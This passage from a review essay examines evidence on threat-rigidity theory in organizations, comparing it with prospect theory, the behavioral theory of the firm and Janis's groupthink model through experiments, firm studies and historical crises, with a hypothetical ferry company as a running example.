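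The studies do not show whether that penalty harms the organization. Halinski and colleagues point out that a company facing extinction may need the radical ideas its managers mark down. But they did not assess whether any of the ideas were good, and a manager with little money left could sensibly prefer an employee who is not proposing to rebuild the business. The studies also do not show how the penalty arises. Halinski and colleagues attribute it to overloaded managers who want to keep control and save money, but they measured only the resulting ratings.

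### Rigidity before the threat

According to press reports, managers at the technology company had warned internally that the flagship product had several problems. The company launched it anyway, and it sold poorly. Halinski and colleagues treat those poor sales as the threat. The company's leaders may have had good reasons to go ahead, but if they were already ignoring bad news, their inflexibility helped cause the threat and was not a response to it.

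Muurlink, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *Managerial autism*, make a similar argument about five Australian firms founded shortly before the global financial crisis. The five were among the minority of Australian firms that grew rapidly between 2005 and 2010. They went through shocks in the wider economy, but their own growth also caused stress, much of it the kind that people find exciting. This internal stress was largely independent of outside events.

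Muurlink and colleagues concluded that rigidity can cause a crisis as well as result from one. They focused on how the firms managed their employees' performance, and argued that managing it inflexibly during a crisis is likely to create more stress. If they are right, rigid management can cause strain, which then makes management more rigid. This loop could also start without any outside threat, because a firm that is growing quickly can outgrow its methods while everything appears to be going well.

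The study covers only five firms, all of the same unusual type, so it can't establish how often this happens. It is more useful as a reason to doubt other research. If a survey finds that companies in trouble have more centralized control and use less information than healthy ones, that result would fit threat-rigidity, but it would also fit the simpler theory that running a company this way leads to trouble.

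The ferry company from the previous section could produce such a result if its owner had always made every decision herself and never read a traffic forecast, and the company began losing money as a consequence. A researcher who arrived after the losses would find a threatened company with a controlling owner and little information, as the hypothesis predicts. The researcher would have had to visit several years earlier to see that she had always run the company this way.

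Statistical models do not remove this problem if all the data come from a single survey. Martins used a questionnaire to test a model in which a firm's reputation affects its rigidity, and its rigidity affects its market orientation, roughly how closely it follows its customers and competitors. The data fitted the model, but rigidity could also damage a firm's reputation. A firm that pays little attention to its customers is also already restricting information, so market orientation may partly measure rigidity itself.

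Experiments avoid reverse causation because the researcher introduces the threat. In Kamphuis's experiment, the leaders' controlling behavior could not have caused the warning about oxygen. Amabile and Conti's survey from before the cuts also helps guard against reverse causation, although the company's market had probably begun to shift by then, and some managers may already have been worried.

### Measuring threat and its effects

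Researchers who study firms can often see the accounts but not what managers believe. The easy solution is to infer threat from poor performance, but this can misclassify firms in both directions. The ferry company's ticket sales held up well in the two years before the bridge opened, so a researcher using its accounts would have classed it as safe. Another firm's sales might fall sharply because its owners planned to close a branch, and nobody there would feel threatened.

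Poor performance also limits what a firm can do, whatever its managers believe. A company without cash stops experimenting because it cannot pay for experiments. Its managers might have gathered more information than ever, consulted widely and correctly concluded that they had to cut costs. A researcher has to look at how managers reached the decision to tell whether it came from narrowed thinking or a lack of money.

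Many tests measure only the final response, so they cannot show what produced it. If a firm under threat keeps its old strategy, its managers may have restricted information, constricted control or done both. They may also have acted out of habit, since organizations tend to repeat what they are good at even when nothing threatens them. Measuring a single outcome can also miss a mixed response. Clark Gilbert found that newspapers facing competition from the internet invested heavily in it but ran their new websites much like their old papers. They would have looked flexible in a study that measured only spending.

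The experiments already use some better measures. Kamphuis's software recorded which messages people opened and whom they told, so it could detect a loss of information even if nobody had noticed it. In a real organization, a researcher could count the people a director consults and the options in board papers, and record who approves decisions. These records would have to start before the threat and continue after it, and preferably also cover similar organizations that escaped it. Managers would also have to report how threatened they feel during the crisis, because they may remember it differently once they know how it ended.

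Studies that cite threat-rigidity often stray from its core arguments, and DeBode and colleagues found that researchers had done little to develop the theory. The number of citations is therefore a poor guide to how well supported it is. A study that applies the name to any cautious decision in a bad year adds a citation without testing whether threat narrowed information or control. DeBode and colleagues also want researchers to work out when rigidity is appropriate, which is hard because studies so often record whether an organization changed but not whether it should have.

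The studies of creativity are an example of how later research drops parts of the original model. In the 1981 model, a group's reaction depends partly on whether it blames an outside source or itself. Halinski and colleagues used a threat from inside the company in one experiment and a threat from a competitor in the other, which might have let them test for a difference. But their theory treated the two sources alike, and they meant the second experiment to repeat the first. The penalty for radical ideas was larger when the company's own product had failed, but participants also found that failure more threatening than a rival's success, so the result doesn't settle whether the source of the threat matters.

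## Whether threatened organizations become cautious or gamble

Threat-rigidity implies that an organization in trouble will stick to what it knows, which usually means being cautious. Two equally influential theories predict that it will take more risks. Researchers have proposed several ways to reconcile these predictions, but some of the proposals could explain almost any result.

### Why losses might encourage gambling

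The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced prospect theory in 1979 to describe how people choose between risky options. In their account, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their current position, and each extra dollar lost hurts a little less than the one before. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, gave this formula for the value of a loss:

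v(x) = −λ(−x)^β

Here x is the change in money, negative for a loss. The exponent β is below 1, so each additional dollar matters less than the one before, and the multiplier λ makes a loss weigh more than an equal gain. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates were 0.88 for the exponent and 2.25 for the multiplier.

Suppose the owner of the ferry company has to choose between a certain loss of 50 and an even chance of losing 100 or nothing. The average loss is 50 either way, but the values differ:

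- Certain loss: −2.25 × 50^0.88 ≈ −70
- Gamble: ½ × (−2.25 × 100^0.88) ≈ −65

Losing 100 is worse than losing 50, but not twice as bad, so the gamble has the less negative value and the theory predicts that she will take it. The full theory also adjusts the probabilities, which would make this gamble slightly more attractive.

The multiplier appears in both lines, so it doesn't affect this choice. It discourages gambling only when a gain is also possible. If the owner has already written off the 50, the same gamble looks to her like an even chance of gaining or losing 50. Its value is then about −20, and she does better by refusing. The prediction therefore depends on her reference point, and a researcher who has to guess it can explain either choice.

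Tversky and Kahneman based their estimates on 25 graduate students. The typical student considered an even chance of losing $100 about as bad as losing $42 for certain, and so would rather gamble than accept a certain loss of $50. But the students became cautious when a loss was unlikely. They considered a 5 percent chance of losing $100 about as bad as a certain loss of $8, although the average loss was only $5. The theory therefore predicts that people will gamble when a loss is likely, but not when it is unlikely. The students were also making hypothetical choices as individuals, although the management scholar Glen Whyte has used the theory to explain policy fiascoes.

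Cyert and March's behavioral theory of the firm, published in 1963, makes a similar prediction about organizations. Managers set a target, called an aspiration level, based on their firm's past performance or on how similar firms are doing. When performance falls below the target, they search for a solution, and they become more willing to make risky changes as the gap grows.

In *Less Likely to Fail*, Audia and Greve (2006) found only six studies showing that performance below target affected how much risk firms took. Firms took more risk as performance fell in four of the studies and less in the other two. The researchers who found less risk-taking had predicted more, so their results are hard to dismiss as wishful thinking.

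### Attention to the target or to survival

James March and Zur Shapira suggested that managers switch between two reference points, the target and the point at which the organization would fail. When performance falls short of the target, a manager who concentrates on the target takes risks to close the gap, while one who concentrates on survival avoids risk because they see the shortfall as a step toward failure.

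Suppose the ferry company aims for an annual profit of $200,000 and would have to close if it lost $300,000. If the owner focuses on whichever of these figures is closer, she will try something risky after a $100,000 profit and play it safe after a $250,000 loss.

This idea could explain any result if researchers decided afterwards which point the managers had been watching. Audia and Greve made it testable by assuming in advance that managers attend to the closer point, and that large firms are further from failure because they can absorb more losses. If the ferry company could survive a loss of $1 million, for example, a loss of $250,000 would leave it closer to its target than to failure. As performance worsens, small firms should therefore take less risk and large firms should take more.

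Audia and Greve tested this with data on 11 Japanese shipbuilders from 1974 to 1995. The smallest had 538 employees and the largest 78,104. They treated factory expansion as a risk because demand for ships fluctuates sharply and a firm cannot easily get rid of a shipyard it no longer needs. They compared each firm's return on equity, its profit relative to its owners' stake, with its recent record. They estimated that each further five percentage points below that record reduced the smallest firm's machinery by about 4 percent and increased the largest firm's by about 14 percent.

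The results for small firms were fairly consistent. Large firms took more risk by some measures and showed no clear response by others. Audia and Greve controlled for cash flow, so a lack of cash alone does not explain the small firms' caution. But that caution may have been good judgment, since expansion significantly increased small firms' debts but not large firms'. Audia and Greve inferred managers' focus of attention from firm size, so they could not tell whether threatened managers had failed to think of risky options or had considered and rejected them.

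Ross (2021), in *Aspirations or survival*, tested the role of attention more directly with four randomized studies. In the first, people concentrating on a target were more likely to choose a risky option when they were below it than above it. This supports the theory's claim about targets, which prospect theory and the behavioral theory had already predicted.

The part about survival has a weakness, because caution protects an organization only if the cautious option would keep it alive. If the ferry company is certain to close next year unless something changes, its owner gains nothing by refusing a gamble, and she might take the biggest risk available even while concentrating entirely on survival.

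In *The structuring of organizational attention and the enactment of economic adversity*, the management scholar William Ocasio set out to reconcile the rival predictions that threatened organizations become cautious and that they gamble. He argued that a firm's rules, resources and relationships direct its members' attention by influencing which problems and solutions reach which decision-makers. His ideas grew into the attention-based view of the firm, which is still an active field, and he contributed to *Research frontiers on the attention-based view of the firm* (Joseph, Laureiro-Martinez and colleagues, 2024).

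One of Ocasio's working papers from 1993, *Failure-Induced Change and Threat-Rigidity Under Economic Adversity*, was about whether firms in trouble choose a new chief executive from inside or outside. He argued that once an organization has adopted a program, it remembers that program as a script that links a type of situation to a series of actions. A firm that has hired an outsider before should therefore be more likely to do so again. Organizations also pick up scripts from others in their field.

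Researchers can test this prediction against company records, but they would show an effect of threat only if precedent mattered more in bad years than in good ones. Ocasio's argument also implies that a change that looks bold from outside may be routine for the firm, as when a board replaces its chief executive with an outsider after every bad year.

### Losing money and losing control

In *Cognitive Underpinnings of Institutional Persistence and Change*, George, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2006) argued that the two theories describe different kinds of threat. Prospect theory deals mainly with the loss of resources, such as money, while threat-rigidity deals with the loss of control, when an organization cannot tell what its actions will achieve. They cited Ocasio's observation that prospect theory applies to options with well-specified risks, while threat-rigidity applies when the odds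 are unknown. They therefore expected organizations to take risks when they might lose resources and to be cautious when they might lose control.

The two threats often occur together, but not always. In the surveys that George and colleagues cite, managers' ratings of the two correlated at 0.50 to 0.56, so each accounted for only about a quarter to a third of the variation in the other. March and Shapira's interviews also suggest that managers treat them differently. The managers agreed that missing a target justified taking more risk, but they also felt more justified in taking risks when large assets made them confident of staying in control.

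Chattopadhyay, Glick and Huber (2001) had already tested the distinction in *Organizational Actions in Response to Threats and Opportunities*. They separately measured the aspects of threat that matter in each theory, and compared a model in which threats and opportunities led directly to certain actions with one in which the response also depended on the organization's characteristics. Threats had the effects that earlier research predicted, both directly and in combination with those characteristics, but opportunities did not.

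The result for threats is the best support for separating loss from lack of control, but the result for opportunities fits poorly with what George and colleagues predicted. They expected organizations to follow convention when they might gain resources and to break with it when they might gain control.

George and colleagues were interested in whether organizations keep the approval of outsiders they depend on, so they defined a safe action as one that other respected organizations already take. Such an action may differ from an organization's own dominant response. One of their examples of playing safe after losing control is the Eastern European firms that copied the methods of successful Western companies after communism. Those methods were conventional in the West but a drastic change for the firms. George and colleagues' prediction could therefore be correct even when threat-rigidity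 was wrong.

George and colleagues also considered managers who cannot tell which kind of threat they face. They expected these managers to respond to both kinds, taking substantive action on the threat from whoever had more power over the organization and symbolic action on the other. For example, if the county might cut the ferry company's subsidy and a weaker passengers' association wanted a say in the timetable, the owner might experiment with fares but set up only a token consultation committee.

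Without more detail, this proposal fits almost any mixture of bold and cautious behavior. To test it, a researcher would have to find out in advance how managers saw each threat and who had more power, then check which plans they carried out. George and colleagues suggested using interviews and questionnaires but did not test the proposal. They took their examples from earlier studies and inferred afterwards which kind of threat each organization had perceived.

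### Selling failed acquisitions

A company that regrets buying a business can sell it or keep trying to make it work. Shimizu (2007), in *Prospect theory, behavioral theory, and the threat-rigidity thesis*, followed these decisions over time at publicly held American firms. As De Schryver describes the study, Shimizu treated selling as risk-taking and argued that the size of the loss determined which theories applied. Prospect theory and the behavioral theory both predict more risk-taking after a small loss, but after a large one, prospect theory predicts more and threat-rigidity predicts less. Sales of acquired businesses should therefore become more common as performance falls, but the increase should taper off when losses are large.

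Shimizu found this pattern and concluded that no single theory could explain the decisions. A steady increase or a decline in sales would have counted against the prediction. But the increase might also taper off because nobody wants to buy the worst businesses, and Shimizu called the evidence preliminary.

De Schryver objects that Shimizu avoided the dispute by applying each theory to a different range of losses, since the 1981 article did not limit threat-rigidity to large losses. De Schryver also doubts that prospect theory describes managers well, because managers can usually wait and learn more before taking a risk, while people in the experiments had to choose at once between options with stated odds.

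Selling is also not clearly the risky choice. A sale makes the loss certain, while keeping the business leaves some chance that it will recover. Prospect theory therefore predicts that managers will keep the business, just as the owner in the worked example preferred the gamble to the certain loss. If researchers can call the same sale bold or cautious, they can use it to support either side.

Hayward and Shimizu (2006), in *De-commitment to losing strategic action*, compared 68 firms that sold acquisitions with 68 that did not, and concluded that executives' willingness to sell a poorly performing one depended on how they accounted for it mentally. Managers may also hold on to a business because they paid a lot for it. To isolate this effect, Guenzel (2020) compared acquisitions from the same year whose costs had changed by different amounts because the stock market moved after the companies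 agreed on terms. If researchers had a similar source of chance variation in losses, they could much more easily tell whether threat itself changes what managers do.

### Gambling on the familiar

Much of the disagreement comes from treating risk and novelty as the same thing. Prospect theory is about how widely the possible outcomes vary, while threat-rigidity is about whether an organization falls back on what it already does. An organization can gamble and be rigid at once if it stakes more on its one familiar method.

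Suppose the ferry owner responds to the planned bridge by borrowing against all her boats to buy a large, fast ferry for the same route. If enough islanders prefer it to the bridge, the company recovers. If they don't, she loses the boats as well. This is a huge gamble, but it takes no new thinking about what the company does. Her options differ in both respects:

| | Familiar method | New method |
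|---|---|---|
| **Small stake** | Cut winter sailings | Try one freight trip to the second island |
| **Large stake** | Borrow heavily for a faster ferry on the same route | Refit the whole fleet for freight |

A study that measured only how much the owner risked would count the fast ferry as evidence against threat-rigidity. The same problem affects the evidence from Japanese shipbuilders. The large firms took a risk by buying more machinery as their returns fell, but this did not change what business they were in. Audia and Greve separated expansion from changes in what the factories did, such as adding or dropping ship repairs, and tested their predictions only on expansion. Their results therefore do not show that the large firms became more flexible.

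De Schryver cites an argument by Theresa Lant and Amy Hurley that helps explain this behavior. They argued that organizations typically commit more to a failing strategy when they are only slightly below target, because managers still believe they can close the gap by carrying out the strategy better. Clark Gilbert's distinction between resource rigidity (where an organization puts its money) and routine rigidity (how it uses that money) also helps, since an organization could invest heavily without adopting new methods.

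Threat-rigidity and prospect theory might describe two stages of the same decision. Threat would first reduce the number of options that managers consider, and the prospect of a loss would then lead them to choose a risky one from those left. If so, a threatened organization will compare fewer options than before and choose one with a wider range of possible outcomes. The ferry company's owner, for example, never considered a single freight trip, which would have risked far less than the new boat.

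## Groupthink and the part that threat plays in it

In the threat-rigidity model, people consider fewer alternatives because they expect harm. Irving Janis, a psychologist at Yale, thought members of a close group could do the same because they wanted to agree with one another. He called this groupthink. In his theory, threat makes groupthink more likely, but cohesion is the main cause.

### Janis's model

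In April 1961, about 1,400 CIA-trained Cuban exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in Cuba, hoping to overthrow Fidel Castro. His forces defeated them within three days. According to the Yale Alumni Magazine, Janis wondered how President Kennedy and his advisers could have been "taken in by such a stupid, patchwork plan." He had been studying groups of ordinary citizens, who often sought agreement when they felt strong solidarity. He suspected the same thing had happened in the White House.

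Janis then looked at other American failures, including the lack of preparation at Pearl Harbor and the escalation of the Vietnam War. *Beyond Fiasco* (Aldag and Fuller, 1993) describes the resulting model as a chain. Certain conditions lead members to seek agreement, which produces eight symptoms. The symptoms lead to seven defects in how the group decides, which make a good outcome unlikely.

Janis considered cohesion necessary for groupthink but not sufficient. He thought structural faults made groupthink more likely, such as little contact with outsiders, a leader who pushed one solution, no set procedure for weighing options, or members with similar backgrounds and beliefs. A stressful situation also made it more likely. Members might face an outside threat with little hope of finding a better answer than their leader's, or have lost confidence after recent failures, a very hard task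 or a moral dilemma.

| Symptom | What members do |
|---|---|
| Illusion of invulnerability | Feel sure that they will succeed |
| Belief in the group's morality | Assume that whatever they choose is right |
| Collective rationalization | Explain away warnings |
| Stereotypes of outsiders | See opponents as too weak, stupid or evil to take seriously |
| Self-censorship | Keep their doubts to themselves |
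| Illusion of unanimity | Take silence for agreement |
| Pressure on dissenters | Treat objections as disloyal |
| Mindguarding | Shield the group from unwelcome information |

Arthur Schlesinger, a historian on the White House staff, opposed the Bay of Pigs invasion in private memos but said little in the meetings, which was self-censorship. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, acted as a mindguard when he learned of Schlesinger's doubts and told him not to press them.

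Most of the seven defects are failures to search or check. The group considers too few alternatives and objectives, searches poorly for information and favors information that supports its choice. It doesn't re-examine that choice or the options it rejected, and it makes no contingency plans. In 1961, Kennedy's advisers believed that if the landing failed, the exiles could escape to the Escambray Mountains, which were about 80 miles away across swamp and rough country.

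### The two decisions of October 1962

Many of the same advisers helped Kennedy through the missile crisis eighteen months later, and Janis considered their work a model of good decision-making. They discussed diplomacy, a blockade, air strikes and an invasion. Kennedy stayed away from some of the meetings, which made it easier for others to argue. At one point the advisers split into groups that drafted rival plans and criticized each other's.

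The psychologist Clark McCauley disagreed in part. In a 1989 reanalysis that Esser (1998) describes in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, a review of groupthink research, McCauley pointed out that the advisers had made two decisions. They quickly agreed that the United States had to respond with military force, and then carefully considered what kind of force to use before choosing the blockade. He classed the first decision as groupthink and only the second as careful. If he was right, the same people fell into groupthink and got out of it within a few days, and their celebrated debate covered only the options their hasty agreement had left open.

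McCauley also checked Janis's cases for eight conditions that should produce groupthink. He found five of them in the Bay of Pigs decision and six in the agreement on force, but also five in the choice of a blockade. Pearl Harbor, a groupthink case, had only three, while the Marshall Plan, one of Janis's examples of good decision-making, had four. Cohesion and outside threat were high in every case, as Aldag and Fuller point out, so neither could explain why some decisions were better than others. McCauley thought the best predictors were isolation from outsiders, a leader who promoted one solution, and similar members, though evidence from eight decisions is only suggestive.

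Some of the declassified documents, memoirs and oral histories that have since become available to historians cast doubt on Janis's account of the Bay of Pigs and Vietnam. In *Twenty-Five Years of Groupthink Theory and Research*, Turner and Pratkanis (1998) mention an alternative explanation, that officials may go along with a plan because they want to keep their political power. An official with this motive might stay silent even in a group of people he dislikes.

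### Telling groupthink from threat-rigidity

Suppose the owner of a ferry company and her four managers have been friends for twenty years. Business is good, and they agree after five minutes to buy another boat just like the others. Groupthink might explain this, but threat-rigidity can't, because nobody feels threatened. Now suppose a bank puts five strangers in charge of a failing ferry company and they consider only two options. The five don't yet care about belonging to the group, so groupthink can't explain this, but threat-rigidity might.

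Most real cases are less clear, partly because an outside threat can itself increase cohesion if members expect to beat it. When the members of a close and frightened group agree too soon, researchers therefore can't easily tell whether cohesion would have led them to agree without the threat.

The two theories also suggest different moods. Threatened people expect serious harm, but members of a group with an illusion of invulnerability expect to succeed. Paul 't Hart, a Dutch political scientist, accounted for both by distinguishing two kinds of groupthink. In collective avoidance, members fear failure and avoid thinking about it. In collective overoptimism, they see a chance of great success and ignore the risks. He classed the Iran–Contra affair, in which Reagan administration officials secretly sold arms to Iran, as collective overoptimism. Of the two kinds, only collective avoidance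 looks much like threat-rigidity.

Gladstein and Reilly, who found that threat restricted information in their Tycoon simulation, noticed that groupthink and threat-rigidity make similar predictions. But Aldag and Fuller report that threat did not significantly change how widely members of the Tycoon groups shared influence. Gladstein and Reilly suggested that the groups' norms and the demands of the task might have kept control from narrowing. They varied threat but not cohesion, so their study could not show whether one depends on the other.

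### Varying threat and cohesion separately

In *Threat, Cohesion, and Group Effectiveness*, Turner, Pratkanis and colleagues (1992) divided 180 students into 60 groups of three and varied both threat and cohesion. To create cohesion, they gave some groups names such as Barracuda, handed out matching name tags and had members spend five minutes listing what they had in common. The other groups got no name and listed their differences.

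To create threat, the experimenters put a video camera in the room and told students that recordings of groups that worked badly would be shown in training classes on campus and in companies. The low-threat groups had no camera and were told only that they were trying out a new case.

Each group then advised a factory where work was piling up in front of Joe, an aging worker on an assembly team. Two coders scored the solutions from 1 to 7. Hiring more workers scored 1 because the case materials ruled it out. Taking Joe off the job, the answer most groups think of, scored 3. The best answer, rotating the workers every hour so that nobody fell far behind, scored 7.

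| Groups | Quality of solution (1–7) | Threat that members reported afterward (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| High threat, high cohesion | 2.39 | 2.47 |
| High threat, low cohesion | 3.87 | 1.99 |
| Low threat, high cohesion | 3.40 | 2.01 |
| Low threat, low cohesion | 2.32 | 2.38 |

The cohesive groups under threat did badly, as Janis would have expected, but groups with neither threat nor cohesion did just as badly. Groups with threat but no cohesion produced the best solutions, and their lead over the two worst sets of groups was statistically significant. Threatened and unthreatened cohesive groups did not differ significantly, so this experiment alone doesn't show that threat harmed cohesive groups.

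The results also fit poorly with threat-rigidity. When cohesion was low, threat improved the average solution by about a point and a half, perhaps because it made students try harder. There was no sign that threat restricted information. Students under threat remembered as many facts about the case, asked for as much further information and listed as many alternatives as the others. They were somewhat less likely to say that they had stopped searching once they found an acceptable answer. The worst groups averaged well below 3, so at least some of them must have given a worse answer than the obvious one, which means they weren't just falling back on a dominant response.

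The symptoms of groupthink did not appear together in the groups where the theory predicted them. Members of cohesive groups said they were more confident and saw less risk in their solutions, but they also said they felt more comfortable raising objections. Turner and colleagues had warned that such answers might be misleading, because members of a group with groupthink may not notice it or admit it.

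The most serious problem, shown in the last column of the table, is that students in the high-threat groups did not, on the whole, report feeling more threatened than the others. If threat depends on what people believe, it isn't clear that the camera threatened them. The two sets of groups that reported feeling most threatened did produce the worst solutions, which would fit threat-rigidity better than the official comparison does. But the differences are no more than half a point, and students answered after finishing the task, so they may have felt uneasy because they knew they had done badly.

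In a second experiment, 72 students went through the same cohesion exercise and then filled out questionnaires. The exercise increased cohesion on two established questionnaires, but not on the one that Turner and colleagues had used before.

Their third experiment used a stronger threat. All 41 groups went through the cohesion exercise, and those under threat also signed a form that allowed Turner and colleagues to show the recording. This time they did report feeling more threatened. To give some of these groups an excuse for doing badly, the researchers played synthesizer music while they worked, after telling them that it would probably distract them and hurt their performance. Anyone who later watched the recording would also see a sign about the music. A trial with 40 other groups had shown that the music was harmless.

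Cohesive groups averaged 3.66 without threat and 2.17 under threat. Groups under threat that had the excuse averaged 3.68, although they felt as threatened as those without it. The threatened groups took about 26 minutes to reach a solution, compared with 20 for the unthreatened ones, so they hadn't rushed. Again, the number of facts and alternatives that members reported did not change.

Turner and colleagues concluded that members of a cohesive group under threat try to protect its good image. People who fear looking incompetent sometimes create an obstacle they can blame later, even if it makes them do worse. The music gave these groups something to blame, so they didn't need to sabotage themselves. If this is right, the harm comes from threat to the group's reputation, not from threat in general. It would also complicate the 1981 model, in which blaming an outside source makes a group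 more uniform, because having something outside to blame seems to have helped the group think in this experiment.

The excuse result is the best evidence in this literature that threat can harm a cohesive group and that the harm is reversible. But the participants were students who risked a little embarrassment, not serious harm to their vital interests. It is also unclear how the threat lowered quality, because none of the measures of information changed.

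### Leaders matter more than friendship

Other experiments mostly varied cohesion and leadership. Esser reviewed eleven laboratory studies and found that a leader who pushes for one solution fairly reliably narrows the discussion, but that cohesion does not.

In 1977, Matie Flowers gave four-person groups the problems of a troubled high school to solve. She had trained some leaders to press for their own solution and others to encourage discussion. The groups with directive leaders proposed fewer solutions and used fewer of the available facts, whether members were friends or strangers. In 1985, Carrie Leana found that groups with directive leaders discussed fewer solutions and tended to accept the leader's, although members agreed with it less in private. She also found that strangers held back more information than students who had worked together for 15 weeks, the opposite of what Janis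 predicted.

Aldag and Fuller point out that if an experimenter tells a leader to discourage alternatives, the group will discuss fewer of them almost by definition. The finding means more when leaders aren't told how to act. Eugene Fodor and Terry Smith chose leaders by how strongly they desired power, and groups whose leaders desired it most shared fewer facts and considered fewer options. But few of these experiments found that directive leadership led to a worse final decision.

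The result for cohesion is harder to interpret because researchers have created cohesion in different ways. Some used groups of friends, others offered a prize, and others told students that their personalities were compatible. Brian Mullen and colleagues combined nine studies in 1994 and found no overall relationship between cohesion and the quality of decisions. They found tentative evidence that cohesion may do harm in large groups whose members simply like one another, but not when it comes from pride in the group or commitment to the task.

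The same uncertainty affects the historical cases. The psychologist Bertram Raven found that the men around President Nixon during the Watergate cover-up often disliked each other but desperately wanted to stay in the group. Janis replied that the five men who made the main decisions got on well at the time. If cohesion means wanting to belong to the group, Nixon's staff were cohesive whether or not they liked each other.

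Turner and Pratkanis found that threat had rarely affected how laboratory groups made decisions. But in most of these studies, the crisis was part of a story the student participants read, such as a school facing a strike. It had no real consequences for them, so these studies are weak evidence about people who are under threat themselves.

The most complete test of Janis's model gave it little support. In an experiment described in Aldag's *Groupthink* (2022), Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the model's predictions at once. Two held up, and seven relationships were significantly the opposite of what the model predicted. Park concluded that Janis was "only partially correct," which Aldag considers far too kind.

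### Company teams in a crisis

Choi and Kim (1999), in *The Organizational Application of Groupthink and Its Limitations in Organizations*, surveyed 108 employees from 30 teams at five large corporations, in areas such as sales, planning and finance. Each team chose a crisis from the past year that had involved threat, surprise and time pressure, and members rated how the team had behaved and how well it had resolved the crisis.

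The six symptoms that Choi and Kim measured formed two clusters. One included pressure on dissenters, rationalization and self-censorship. The other, which they named group identity, included belief in the team's morality, unanimity and invulnerability. To keep one person's mood from affecting every answer, they compared some members' ratings with those of their teammates.

Teams that suppressed dissent also reported more defects in their decisions, with a correlation of 0.44. But their reported performance was only slightly worse, and the difference could easily be due to chance. Teams with a strong group identity reported fewer defects and better performance, with correlations of −0.41 and 0.47. Confidence may help a team carry out its decision, which Janis's model doesn't cover. But success also makes people remember their team as confident and united. Answers to the three identity questions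 also weren't very consistent with each other.

Contact with people outside the team was the best predictor of reported performance, with a correlation of 0.56. Choi and Kim note that, according to threat-rigidity theory, groups under threat loosen these ties. Their data can't show whether outside contact caused the better results, but a causal link is plausible because a team in trouble often needs other people's help or resources.

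### Testing the model against history

In one of the larger historical tests, *Decision Making during International Crises*, Herek, Janis and Huth (1987) scored 19 crises since the Second World War for the seven defects. Outside experts separately rated how each crisis had affected American interests and international conflict. The more defects there were, the worse the outcome tended to be on both counts.

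Welch (1989), in *Crisis Decision Making Reconsidered*, objected to both the conclusions and the scoring. He argued that new evidence showed the sources used to score the Cuban missile crisis, the best documented of the 19 crises, were incomplete. If that score was unreliable, the others might be too. Herek, Janis and Huth (1989) replied in the same issue with *Quality of U.S. Decision Making during the Cuban Missile Crisis*.

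Even if the scores were accurate, the 1987 study tested only the last causal link in the groupthink model, between defects in decision-making and outcomes. A group can fail to consider alternatives because it is cohesive, threatened, tired or badly led, and the defect would look the same in each case.

In *The process-outcome connection in foreign policy decision making*, Schafer and Crichlow (2002) examined how the situation leaders faced, the structure of their group and its handling of information related to outcomes in 31 cases from 1975 to 1993. Twenty-one foreign policy experts rated the outcomes. The situation had very little to do with how well leaders processed information or with the outcome. Group structure and the handling of information both mattered for the outcome.

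Tetlock, Peterson and colleagues (1992), in *Assessing political group dynamics*, had reached a similar result in ten cases. They sorted a standard set of statements about each group by how well each statement fitted historians' accounts of the decision, then compared the resulting profile with ideal profiles of groupthink and of careful decision-making. The results mostly matched Janis's classification of his cases. However, a statistical model of the links in his theory supported only part of it. Structural and procedural faults strongly predicted agreement-seeking, which in turn predicted the symptoms of groupthink and the defects in decision-making. Cohesion and a provocative situation, the category that includes threat, predicted agreement-seeking only weakly, and Tetlock and colleagues suggested dropping both from the model.

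This is a problem for the view that threat narrows decision-making in governments, but not a decisive one, because nearly every case in these studies was a crisis of some kind. If leaders felt threatened in all of them, the studies could not show what threat does, just as a study of only smokers could not show what smoking does. They do show that among leaders in serious situations, how a group works matters more than how provocative the situation is.

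### Fiascoes chosen in hindsight

Aldag and Fuller mainly object that researchers tend to start with a disaster and then look for groupthink. People who know a decision turned out badly tend to infer that the process was bad too. They may then read confidence as an illusion of invulnerability, or agreement as an illusion of unanimity, though they would have praised both if the plan had worked. If researchers study only failures, they can't tell whether successful groups have the same symptoms.

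NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 despite engineers' warnings about the cold, and it broke apart soon after liftoff. Esser and J. S. Lindoerfer found 88 statements relevant to groupthink in the official report on the accident. Twice as many statements supported a groupthink explanation as contradicted it, and the proportion of supporting statements rose during the last 24 hours before launch. But they had no successful launch for comparison, and Aldag and Fuller point out that any group moves toward agreement as a deadline approaches.

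Work by Tetlock and colleagues at least partly answers this objection. They included two military rescues with disappointing results, the recovery of the ship *Mayaguez* in 1975 and the attempt to free American hostages in Iran in 1980. Neither fitted the groupthink profile, and both showed more signs of careful decision-making. So the method doesn't find groupthink in every failure, although it relied on accounts by historians who knew how each event had turned out.

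Supporters and critics also disagree about how much of the model has to hold. Janis wrote in 1989 that practically all the symptoms should be present, along with the conditions and the defects. By that standard the theory has failed, since no study has confirmed the whole chain. Esser prefers to treat groupthink as a syndrome, which a doctor can diagnose without finding every symptom. Some symptoms can't appear in some groups, because a group with no opponent has nobody to stereotype. Turner and Pratkanis think that each condition has its own effects, which depend on the situation.

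These defenses are reasonable, but they make the theory harder to refute. Confidence and pressure to agree are common in groups that decide well, so finding a few symptoms is weak evidence of groupthink. Aldag argues that people who use "groupthink" to mean only excessive agreement-seeking aren't using Janis's theory, because psychologists had described the dangers of conformity decades before Janis did.

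Glen Whyte used prospect theory to explain the same disasters. In 1989, he suggested that leaders prefer to gamble when they see a choice as one between losses, and that group discussion strengthens this preference. In *Recasting Janis's Groupthink Model* (1998), he added that such groups have too much confidence in what they can do together. This makes them less watchful and more willing to take risks, and they settle on an option that is likely to fail.

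On Whyte's account, a group is most at risk when it believes it can beat the odds. This seems to conflict with Choi and Kim's finding that confident teams did better. Both could be right if confidence helps only until it exceeds a group's ability. Choi and Kim suggested such a curve but had too few teams to test it.

Researchers still argue over the original cases. In *The Application of the Theory of Groupthink to the Cuban Missile Crisis*, Qureshi (2026) told a conference of historians that Janis's theory is probably more relevant to diplomatic history than any theory from international relations. But another case that fits the theory does not answer Aldag and Fuller's criticism unless someone also looks for the same signs of groupthink in decisions that went well.

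### Accountability, procedure and excuses

Janis recommended that leaders keep their preferences to themselves at first, invite outside experts to challenge the group, divide it into subgroups from time to time, and hold a second meeting to reconsider any preliminary decision. Much of this resembles what Kennedy's advisers did when they chose the blockade. Researchers have tested only a few remedies, and usually one at a time.

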